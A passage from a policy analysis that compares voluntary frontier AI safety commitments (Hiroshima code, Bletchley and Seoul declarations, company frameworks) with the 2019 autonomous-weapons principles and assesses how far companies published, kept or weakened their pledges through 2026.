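- assign roles and resources, and report publicly on how it applies all this

The strongest promise in any of the texts is the companies' commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing can keep the risk below the threshold.

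It also has weaknesses. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate". A company may change its approach, but it has to explain why publicly. A company may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets. It has to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks, so it does not have to involve them.

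The four latecomers joined the week before the Paris summit, and the text gives no later deadline for companies in their position.

### The texts side by side

| | 2019 principles | Hiroshima code | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration | Company commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises? | CCW parties | Organisations that choose to commit; the G7 promises monitoring tools | 28 countries and the EU | Ten countries and the EU | 16 companies, later 20 |
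| Who must act? | States | AI developers | Mainly governments | Governments | The same companies |
| What is the main promise? | Keep people responsible; review weapons; assess risks | Test, secure and report on AI systems | Cooperate on research and policy | Support safety institutes and the Hiroshima code | Publish thresholds and hold back models that exceed them |
| By when? | No date | No date in the code; yearly reports for OECD participants | Meet again in 2024 | No date | Frameworks by the Paris summit |
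| Who reports? | Nobody | Organisations that join the OECD framework | Nobody | Nobody | Each company |
| Who checks? | Nobody | The OECD, for completeness | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody in particular |
| What follows from failure? | Nothing specified | Possible removal from the OECD's list | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |

On the scales of obligation, precision and delegation, the texts rank as follows.

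| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 principles | Low | Low, except (e) | Almost none |
| Hiroshima code | Low | Low to moderate | Low: the OECD collects reports |
| Bletchley Declaration | Low | Low | Almost none |
| Seoul Declaration | Low | Low | Almost none |
| Company commitments | Low | Moderate | Almost none |

The company commitments and the Hiroshima code are explicitly voluntary, while some of the 2019 principles restate binding law, so the commitments and the code arguably rank lower on obligation. But the scale measures obligation under international law, which fits company promises poorly. In some countries, a regulator or shareholder could treat a company's broken public promise as a misleading statement, but no one could do the same if a defence ministry broke principle (g).

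The biggest difference is in precision. Anyone can check whether a company published a framework before the Paris summit and whether the framework contains thresholds. The closest match among Abbott and colleagues' examples is the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an explicitly non-binding East–West agreement on security and human rights that was moderately precise and delegated little authority.

A precise rule may not constrain anyone, though. Abbott and colleagues point out that a speed limit of 55 miles per hour has no effect on drivers who already drive at 50, while "drive slowly" might slow them down. Similarly, if a company sets a precise threshold far above what its next few models can do, it has no immediate reason to change anything.

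### The closest and most distant provisions

Action 1 of the Hiroshima code is the provision that most resembles the 2019 text. Principle (g) calls for risk assessments and mitigation in the "design, development, testing and deployment cycle", and action 1 calls on developers to "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle". Neither sets a maximum level of risk. The code is more useful to an engineer because it lists the risks and calls for documentation and outside testing.

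This resemblance is poor evidence that the G7 borrowed from the 2019 principles. All seven members had endorsed them as CCW parties, but the Hiroshima texts cite the OECD's AI principles as their basis and do not mention the 2019 ones. Engineers in many industries also manage risk over a product's life cycle, so a provision as general as (g) will resemble many others.

The principles and the code both address security. Under principle (f), states should consider the risks of hacking, theft and proliferation. Under action 6 of the code, developers should "invest in and implement" security controls, including limited access to model weights and a programme for detecting disloyal insiders. The concern is similar, since a thief who copies a model's weights can use the model without its safeguards, but considering the risk is not enough to satisfy action 6.

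The Hiroshima code also says developers should respect human rights, which the 2019 principles don't mention. But it has no provision as direct as principle (b) on keeping people responsible for particular decisions.

Of the frontier AI commitments, the published risk thresholds differ most from the 2019 text. An equivalent for weapons would have required each defence ministry to publish, by a set date, the point at which it would refuse to field an autonomous weapon, such as a certain rate of mistaken attacks in tests. No CCW party proposed anything like this as a guiding principle.

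The thresholds share a weakness with the legal reviews in principle (e). Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that Austria and others objected in 2019 that states conduct these reviews at their own discretion, so the reviews do not help develop international standards. The twenty companies' separate thresholds could have the same problem unless governments produce the shared thresholds their ministers promised.

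Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, finds during testing that its new model gives chemists good advice on making a nerve agent. Under the Hiroshima code, Larkfield should try to reduce the risk and describe its tests in a public report. The Bletchley Declaration encourages it to be open about the problem, and the Seoul Declaration sets no expectations for it. Under the company commitments, Larkfield has to compare the result with its own threshold.

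Larkfield wrote that threshold itself, and what it must do depends almost entirely on the wording. If the threshold is "useful help to a trained chemist", Larkfield has to fix the model or hold it back, but if it is "enough help for a person with no training", Larkfield can release the model and keep its promise.

### Limits of the comparison

Any CCW party could veto any line of the 2019 principles, while a company that disliked the Seoul commitments could decline to sign. This helps explain why the companies' text is stricter. It also means that the companies that signed may be those that found it easiest to do so, and the UK government acknowledged in its announcement that some might already have published frameworks.

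Governments can also turn a company's promise into law, but no higher authority can do the same with a state's promise. A company may therefore make a voluntary promise partly to avoid regulation or to influence what it will require.

The technologies also differ. A navy buys a ship-defence gun for a known purpose and can test it against the targets it will face. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use, so the AI texts concentrate on what a model can do and how people might misuse it. The weapons principles drew on a large body of existing law, but frontier models had no comparable treaty law in 2023, so an AI commitment can more easily contain something new.

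Evidence is easier to find for AI companies than for armed forces, which keep most of their reviews secret. But companies have commercial reasons to publish safety documents, which reassure customers, investors and possible recruits, so the documents may describe more than the companies do in practice. If companies had published twenty frameworks and armed forces only a handful of policies, that would not show that the AI commitments had more effect.

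The voluntary AI commitments do not cover autonomous weapons, the subject of the 2019 principles. The Hiroshima code's list of risks includes only weapons that AI might help someone build, and the code does not discuss the use of AI by armed forces. The Seoul leaders welcomed a UN resolution on safe AI that applies only outside the military domain. None of the texts forbids selling AI to armed forces. A company could supply an army with a model that recommends targets and still keep its Seoul commitments, provided the risks stayed below the thresholds the company had set.

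### Which texts should change conduct?

If precision and deadlines matter, the company commitments should have had the most visible effect, with several companies publishing their first frameworks shortly before the Paris summit. The best evidence would come from companies that had no framework in May 2024 and no legal duty to write one.

The promise to hold back a model probably had less effect than the promise to publish. It costs a company nothing until a model approaches a threshold, when it may become very expensive. It is probably weakest when a competitor has already released a similar model, because holding back would lose the company sales without much reducing the risk to the public. The text does not address that situation. Companies under such pressure are more likely to revise a threshold, which the commitments allow, than to cancel a product.

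The Hiroshima code should mainly affect what companies disclose. Companies that already have safety teams will describe what those teams do, and less prepared organisations may write down a policy because they are reporting annually. A report that nobody verifies is unlikely to make a developer delay a release.

The two declarations probably had their effects inside governments, in the form of new safety institutes, joint research and further summits. They could still affect companies indirectly if the institutes gain access to models before release, or if the 27 countries agree on thresholds that companies must use instead of their own.

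## What have the frontier AI commitments changed in practice?

The Seoul commitments changed what AI companies publish more than what they build or release. Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a safety framework, and seven or eight of them probably did so because they had promised to. The promise to hold back a dangerous model has held up less well, and by mid-2026 four leading developers had weakened their versions of it. The Hiroshima code has produced public reports, but no one can trace any change in practice to it. The Bletchley and Seoul declarations helped build institutions. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have made some of the companies' promises binding.

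### Who published a safety framework?

The companies' deadline for publishing their frameworks was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published frameworks in March. How many companies met the deadline is less certain. xAI, for example, had only a draft, which covered future models. The company promised a final version within three months but took six.

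METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists who has published and who has not.

| Status | Original 16 signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | None |
| Published a first framework later | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published only a related document | IBM, Samsung | None |
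| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.AI |

The number of companies with a framework seems to have stayed at twelve. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found eight companies without one that November, including all three Chinese signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, still lists no framework for Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai).

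Some of the eight had little to write about. Most of Inflection's staff had left for Microsoft before the Seoul summit, and Samsung mainly needed a policy for AI on its own devices. Mistral is a harder case because it competes with the leading developers. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, since businesses using them can add the safety controls they need. That argument is about who should be responsible for safeguards and does not explain why Mistral promised a framework and then failed to publish one.

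Few Chinese companies signed the commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the organisers approached several before the summit but only Zhipu signed, and it doubts that the others simply lacked interest. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published frameworks either, but they had not signed, so they broke no promise.

The commitments pass the citation test fairly easily for the companies that did publish frameworks. Amazon and Microsoft present theirs as fulfilling the Seoul commitments. OpenAI ties its framework to both Bletchley and Seoul, and calls itself a signatory of the Bletchley Declaration, which only governments signed.

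It is harder to establish whether the commitments led companies to write new frameworks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. But Google DeepMind published its framework only four days before the summit, when it had presumably seen the text it was about to sign, so the commitments may have influenced it. Magic published its policy in 2024, months before it joined. That leaves seven of the original signatories whose frameworks could have resulted from the commitments, and perhaps Nvidia, which signed and published at about the same time.

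The Paris deadline is the best explanation for why firms as different as Amazon, Cohere and G42, an Emirati technology group, all published frameworks in the same few weeks. The EU's duties for developers did not apply until August 2025, and California had no such law yet. The deadline probably also explains why some of the frameworks exist. These companies might have written frameworks anyway, because they were imitating others or expected regulation, but neither reason explains the shared timing. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its own first version in September 2023, so companies were already imitating one another well before Seoul.

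### What the frameworks promise

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, had an online tracker of the commitments when the Paris summit opened. In a press release of 19 February, carried in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the group said that most of the sixteen original signatories had failed to fulfil at least one component. Meta and xAI were among them, although both had published something. Fulfilling every component is a strict standard, but the companies had agreed to all of them.

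*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment. Its researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each score. The criteria cover how a company finds risks, decides which are acceptable, reduces them and organises its decisions.

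Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculate that a company that adopted the best practice from existing frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, so the low median cannot be entirely due to immature science.

Ten of the twelve companies did reasonably well at describing how they decide whether to proceed with a model, but much worse at saying what would make them stop. None scored 25% or more on defining the level of risk it would accept, and most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Many pause provisions used phrases such as "may consider", which make them, like principle (f), almost impossible for an outsider to check.

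Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies wrote, but a company may do more or less than it writes. The Future of Life Institute tried to get closer to practice by surveying companies as well as reading their publications. Anthropic and Meta told it that they had put most of their frameworks into operation, while the institute describes implementation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Its seven reviewers gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns, so the grades are best read as strict.

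### Late and weakened promises

The best-known complaint about lateness concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, says the first safety report came almost a month after the release. In a later update, Google mentioned outside testers but did not name them or say whether any government had taken part.

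Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the British government's institute had been among the testers. It had earlier described the March release as experimental. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on an individual model, so it is debatable whether Google was late. The complaint about outside testers is stronger, because companies had agreed to explain what part, if any, governments play in assessing risks, and Google disclosed the institute's role only under pressure.

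Other companies changed their frameworks. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases. Stelling and colleagues found that in the August version xAI dropped the testing commitment and wrote only that it "may" notify the authorities. In the third version of its framework, Google DeepMind replaced a numerical example of dangerously fast AI research, a doubling of earlier rates, with the phrase "substantially accelerating". It also allowed itself to consider competitors' models when judging how much risk a release would add.

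The Seoul commitments allow such changes but require companies to explain them publicly. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, and its absence is a more definite failure than the changes themselves. They add that a company may simplify a document without changing what its staff do.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of these frameworks, tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a third version, which no longer implied that the company would pause, and explained the change at length.

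Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and finished only after newer models had appeared.
- Governments had moved slowly and had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety.
- Some of the safeguards planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve, such as protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers.

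Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge was weaker than many readers thought. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. The new version keeps the existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It adds a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, which also covers some models that only Anthropic's staff use.

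Williams and Freund were at first negative about the new policy but became more positive, mainly because they thought the published goals and risk reports would make Anthropic more transparent. They also preferred an honest policy to a pledge that Anthropic would not have kept. They still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. Their argument for honesty is persuasive, but it implies that the strongest promise in the original policy was unlikely to bind when it mattered. They also don't address the Seoul text, which Anthropic has not renounced and whose promise to hold back a model has no exception for competitors.

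The change was part of a wider retreat. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if the other leading developers, including those in China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

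### Did any company hold something back?

Two episodes at Anthropic come close to passing the cost test, but neither can be credited to the Seoul commitments. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for some models, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop them. The safeguards changed the product and took work that a company in a hurry might have skipped. But the policy dates from 2023, before the Seoul commitments, which at most gave Anthropic one more reason to follow it.

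In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new Mythos model only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This is the clearest recent case of a developer giving up sales because a model was dangerous. However, hacking had never been a formal risk category in Anthropic's policy, and Williams and Freund note that the February version had removed the policy's references to cyber operations. The company's executives seem to have made the decision on their own judgement, outside the published thresholds that the Seoul commitments call for.

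A developer may have delayed or cancelled a model because of a threshold, and outsiders would probably not know. But that company would have good reason to tell its critics, and none of the four that weakened their pledges has cited such a case.

### Reports under the Hiroshima code

In spring 2025 the OECD published reports from 19 organisations, which its *A milestone in international AI transparency* calls the first tangible outcome of the reporting system. The number had risen to 24 by late that year, according to the Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's research site. Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have filed. Meta, xAI and Mistral could have filed but did not, and the index treats the three Chinese companies as ineligible.

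The OECD's September 2025 analysis of the reports covered technology and telecommunications companies, advisers, researchers and educational institutions. It found that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). The analysis relies on what the organisations chose to report, and it doesn't show that they developed these methods because of the code. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had safety frameworks before the first questionnaire.

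No published evidence shows that any organisation adopted a practice because of the code. A company might, for example, report that it had no programme for detecting disloyal insiders until it read action 6, or that answering the questionnaire exposed a gap which it then closed. Something like this may well have happened, as it may have in the defence ministries that wrote commentaries on the guiding principles in 2020, but companies have little incentive to admit to such gaps.

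Public disclosure across the industry did not clearly improve either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers' transparency about their general-purpose models fell in 2025, the reporting system's first year, after rising the year before. That decline is awkward for a system whose main purpose is transparency, although many things affect the measure and disclosure might have fallen further without the reports.

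The OECD now gives the reports a more commercial purpose. It launched a simpler second version of the reporting process in 2026. Its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said at the launch that sharing practices would "contribute to the adoption of AI" and that the new process would particularly help small and medium-sized businesses (OECD, 2026). The OECD will use reports received by 1 September 2026 in its next analysis (OECD). These reports might provide better evidence, because organisations that filed in both rounds will have described their practices twice.

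### Institutes, a scientific report and two more summits

Britain's AI Safety Institute is the most obvious possible effect of the Bletchley summit. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced it about a week before countries agreed on the summit's declaration, and the United States announced its own institute on the summit's first day. The declaration cannot have caused either announcement, but preparing for the summit probably hurried both governments along.

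The network of AI safety institutes that followed can more plausibly be credited to Seoul. *From Turing to Tomorrow* lists the network's expansion among the outcomes of the Seoul Declaration, and its members met in San Francisco in November 2024. By then the American institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to new models before release, and had tested one of Anthropic's models jointly with its British counterpart. Government testing of this kind was new and cost public money. Both institutes later dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

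The international scientific report is the best evidence that the Bletchley Declaration had a practical effect. The summit commissioned the report, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to build the shared understanding that the declaration called for. A draft appeared at Seoul, a full edition in January 2025 and another, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in February 2026. Nothing similar existed before, and no single government or company had much reason to pay for it alone. The report has also become part of the scrutiny of companies, since its references include the frameworks of Amazon and Naver and the SaferAI assessment. It makes no policy recommendations, so it can affect conduct only if its readers act on its findings.

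The later summits moved away from severe risks. About sixty countries signed the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI in February 2025, including China, which had stayed out of the Seoul Declaration. The United States and Britain refused to sign. No government published an official check on the companies' frameworks, although these were due at that summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, mentions only a civil society tracker.

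India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that dealt mostly with access to AI and economic development. Companies made new voluntary commitments there on sharing data about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages. These commitments are useful, but they do not continue the work on thresholds for severe risks. The 27 countries that agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds had meant to discuss proposals before the Paris summit, but no shared thresholds are known to have followed.

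### Promises that became law

Three laws now cover some of the same ground as the companies' commitments.

The EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. The code requires developers of the most capable models to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

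Mistral has no public framework, so it has not kept its Seoul commitment to publish one. But it may have supplied a framework privately to the AI Office, which is what the later code requires of signatories.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. New York's similar RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

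| Subject | Seoul company commitments | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Set the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable | Describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk |
| Publication | By the Paris summit | On the company's website, with a yearly review |
| Changes | Explain them publicly | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days |
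| A risk nobody can reduce enough | Do not develop or deploy the model | No equivalent duty |
| Breach | No penalty | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is stricter than the Seoul text on almost everything, but it omits the promise to hold back a model. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed it. The EU code goes further than either state's law because its signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, though each company still sets the criteria. Like the countries in the GGE, American legislators found it easier to agree on procedures than on a prohibition.

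SB 53 also lets California fine a company for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but gives cautious companies a reason to leave them out of the framework. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. It puts its more ambitious goals in other documents and calls them public goals, not hard commitments.

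The Seoul commitments only partly explain these laws. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and California's legislature was already debating an earlier safety bill when the companies met in Seoul. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three laws. That is plausible, because legislators can point to twelve existing frameworks if someone objects that writing one is impossible. But Anthropic's 2023 policy was as much a model as the summit text. The Seoul commitments probably helped by spreading the practice of writing frameworks to companies that might otherwise have opposed a requirement to have one.

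The laws have affected the frameworks in turn. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as the American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anything a company has published since late 2025 is harder to credit to the Seoul commitments, because a legal duty is enough to explain it.

### Washington's voluntary system

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Within days the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, a public model in the same class as Mythos. Anthropic could offer it again from 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its next model at the government's request.

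Lawfare (October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The Information (November 2026) reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Pre-release access had begun as a voluntary arrangement with the safety institutes, which gives the system some continuity with the Bletchley and Seoul summits. But the pressure on companies came from export law, which the government could have used without either summit.

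Companies keep making new voluntary commitments. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House plan centred on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In early December several of the same companies agreed to ten principles on "human-centred" AI after talks that followed a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Both agreements are too recent to have changed much. The White House plan's emphasis on audits is promising, since the published frameworks were particularly weak on independent checks.

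### Explaining the difference from the 2019 principles

The table applies the four tests to each text. It lists the companies' promise to publish separately from their promise to hold back a model, because the two had very different results.

| Commitment | Cited? | New? | Another sufficient cause? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul companies: publish a framework | Yes | For seven or eight companies | Not for the timing | Staff time and exposure to critics |
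| Seoul companies: hold back a model | In some frameworks | No clear case | Anthropic's own policy and judgement | Potentially very high |
| Hiroshima code | In the OECD reports | The reports, but no known practice | Existing safety work | Low |
| Bletchley Declaration | In later summit texts | The scientific report | Not for the report | Public money |
| Seoul Declaration | In the institutes' joint work | A wider network | Partly, since institutes already existed | Public money |

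Even the better results of the frontier AI commitments are modest, but the 2019 principles have produced nothing as clear as the companies' frameworks. One possible reason is that a company controls the conduct it promises. Naver's executives could approve a framework within weeks of the summit, while Germany needed more than six years to publish guidelines on military AI. But control only makes a promise easier to keep and doesn't give anyone a reason to keep it. Defence ministries also control their own legal reviews, and Mistral and Zhipu have published no framework even though they fully control their own websites.

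A visible deliverable with a deadline explains more. It fits both the cluster of frameworks in February 2025 and the most productive episode in the history of the principles, when about thirty states wrote commentaries for an August 2020 deadline. The pledge to hold back a model had no date and produced no document, and companies weakened it. But eight signatories missed the Paris deadline without penalty, and governments did no better with their shared thresholds. A deadline seems to work when each party can write the required document alone.

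Outside scrutiny had some effect on what companies disclose. Google said more about its testers after reporters and lawmakers complained, and five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index now answer its survey, though there was little interest at first. Despite the scrutiny, Mistral did not publish, and four companies publicly weakened their pledges. Autonomous weapons have also had many critics, including a global campaign, but those critics had far less to read because ministries keep their reviews secret. Scrutiny may therefore depend on having a public deliverable more than it adds to the deliverable's effect.

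Legislatures made a large difference in California, New York and Brussels, where lawmakers required all large developers to do what some companies were already doing. Nobody could impose a similar duty on the CCW parties, although the European Defence Fund's exclusion of some autonomous weapons, drafted before the parties endorsed the principles, comes close. Legislation also doesn't explain the results for the most important promise, to hold back a dangerous model, because neither California nor New York made that a duty.

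The absence of a military rival is the weakest explanation. It is consistent with companies publishing frameworks, since doing so gives little away to competitors. But Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause pledge closely resemble the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister described at A Coruña, with commercial rivals in place of armies. Military interests are also now involved. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved between 2024 and 2026 from banning military uses to seeking defence work, and the Commerce Department cited national security when it acted against Fable 5.

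Competition does not always lead companies to drop their commitments. In the same week of February 2026 that Anthropic gave up its pause pledge, it refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which cost it its Pentagon business. It thought a pause would leave less careful developers in the lead and end its own influence on safety. Refusing one customer was also expensive, but it did not stop Anthropic from developing its models.
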